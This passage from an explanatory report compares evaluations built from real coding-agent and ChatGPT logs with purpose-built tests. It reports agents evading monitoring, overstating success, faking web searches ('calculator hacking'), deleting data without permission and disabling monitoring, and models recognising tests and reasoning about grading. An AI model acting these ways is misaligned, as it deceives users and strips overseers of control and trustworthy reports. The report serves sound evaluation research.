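This fourfold difference is less convincing than it looks. The rate for all commits together is 0.13, so close to the human rate that agents' commits can have supplied only a few percent of the lines. Since agents wrote virtually all the code in 41% of sessions, human commits must have been much larger. If some human commits added copied libraries or generated files, the extra lines would lower the human rate without people having written safer code. Users also decide which work to give an agent, so agents and people may have done different kinds of work. In the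 SecureVibeBench study, about half of the Semgrep warnings that researchers examined were harmless.

The sessions come from people who chose to try a new tool and make their logs public, so they are not a random sample, and about 16% come from Entire's own repository. If a user abandons all of the agent's work, the tool never saves the session, so the worst failures are the most likely to be missing. Baumann and colleagues estimate that if 20% of sessions were missing for this reason and each would have scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100.

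Privacy and licensing also limit the data. Baumann and colleagues include only repositories whose licences allow redistribution, leave out images, and use software to remove personal details and passwords. Company code, where an agent's mistake might do the most harm, is almost entirely absent.

Evaluators can search these logs for misconduct or turn them into tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), researchers at Transluce examined 8,600 real transcripts from SWE-chat and their own coding agents. Baumann and colleagues report that the study found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded sessions into repeatable tasks in which a language model plays the user. The simulated user corrects the agent only when conditions from the original session recur. These tasks are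 more realistic than a single request, but the simulated user may not react as the real one would have.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

An AI company has far more recorded conversations than outsiders do, and can use them to test a model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. It takes a real conversation with an older model, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI can repeat the check on the new model's real conversations to see whether the test correctly predicted its behaviour.

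Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Among types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while tests made from conversations that had previously caused trouble did so in only seven. OpenAI also draws many of its ordinary evaluations from real traffic, so using real conversations is evidently not enough to make tests predictive if evaluators pick only the hard cases.

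For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions have consequences. OpenAI can't let an untested model run commands that might delete real machines, so another model simulates the result of each command. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the code as it stood at the time, the original session, examples of past results, and read-only access to some services. A GPT-5.4 judge then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the simulator had these resources, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of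 the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when it didn't.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying coding sessions from its own staff. Sol took seriously harmful actions, such as deleting data without permission or disabling monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI says the rates remained low. OpenAI's staff may use agents differently from customers, and they often choose settings that make the model more persistent.

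The ChatGPT data has gaps as well. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and removed identifying details from the rest. Outsiders can't repeat the work on the same data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's data.

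Any sample of ordinary use can miss very rare harms. If a disaster occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. SABER can present an agent with a dangerous command in every run, but it can't measure how often that situation arises in ordinary use. To estimate the risk, an evaluator needs to know both how often the situation arises and how often the agent causes harm when it does.

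### Do models know they are being tested?

Even a realistic task may give a misleading result if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and classify each as ordinary use or an evaluation. They also counted how often the model had reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

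| Source | Identified as a test | Reasoned about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29.06% |
| Monorepo-Bench | 99.51% | 16.91% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| AIME mathematics questions | 99.93% | 1.46% |

Although SWE-bench and OpenAI's private Monorepo-Bench take their tasks from real projects, the model recognised them as tests about as reliably as it recognised tests written to study misbehaviour. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called solution.py. Evaluators could remove some of these signs by giving a task taken from a repository the wording and tools of an ordinary session.

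GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading much less often on the mined coding tasks than on the tests of misbehaviour. But the two groups differ in what they test as well as where they came from. The model did so even less often on the AIME questions, which people wrote for a competition, than on either set of mined tasks, so being constructed can't fully explain the difference. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about grading especially often on impossible coding tasks, where a contradiction may itself be a sign that the task is artificial.

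A model that recognizes it is being tested might behave well because it expects an inspection, or carelessly because it believes nothing in the workspace is real. SABER's high rates of harm could therefore overstate or understate how often the same agents would cause harm in a real company. Recognizing the test should matter less when the task measures ability, such as reproducing a crash in CyberGym, unless the model deliberately does badly or uses the knowledge to cheat.

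### Would both kinds of task rank models the same way?

Scores from separate benchmarks can't settle this, because a difference in ranking may come from the skills being tested. Purpose-built benchmarks often rank the same models differently. When Hu and colleagues ran their 13 models on nine earlier safety benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked third on one that tests risky tool use and last on one that tests resistance to malicious instructions.

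Tests that measure similar behaviour agree to some extent. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites in OpenAI's constructed test, and also took more harmful actions in the replayed coding sessions. GPT-6 Astra beat Sol on old browser flaws and on Irregular's purpose-built hacking challenges. But each comparison covers only two models, and Astra was so much stronger than Sol that almost any reasonable test would have ranked it first.

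A proper comparison would match each mined task with a constructed one that has the same type of flaw, programming language and project size, then run the same agents on both. The rankings from the two sets wouldn't have to match perfectly. When Hu and colleagues ran the same 100 SABER tasks with three different kinds of agent software, the rankings correlated at 0.83 to 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. If mined and constructed tasks agreed about that well, the choice between them would matter no more to a model's rank than the choice of agent software.
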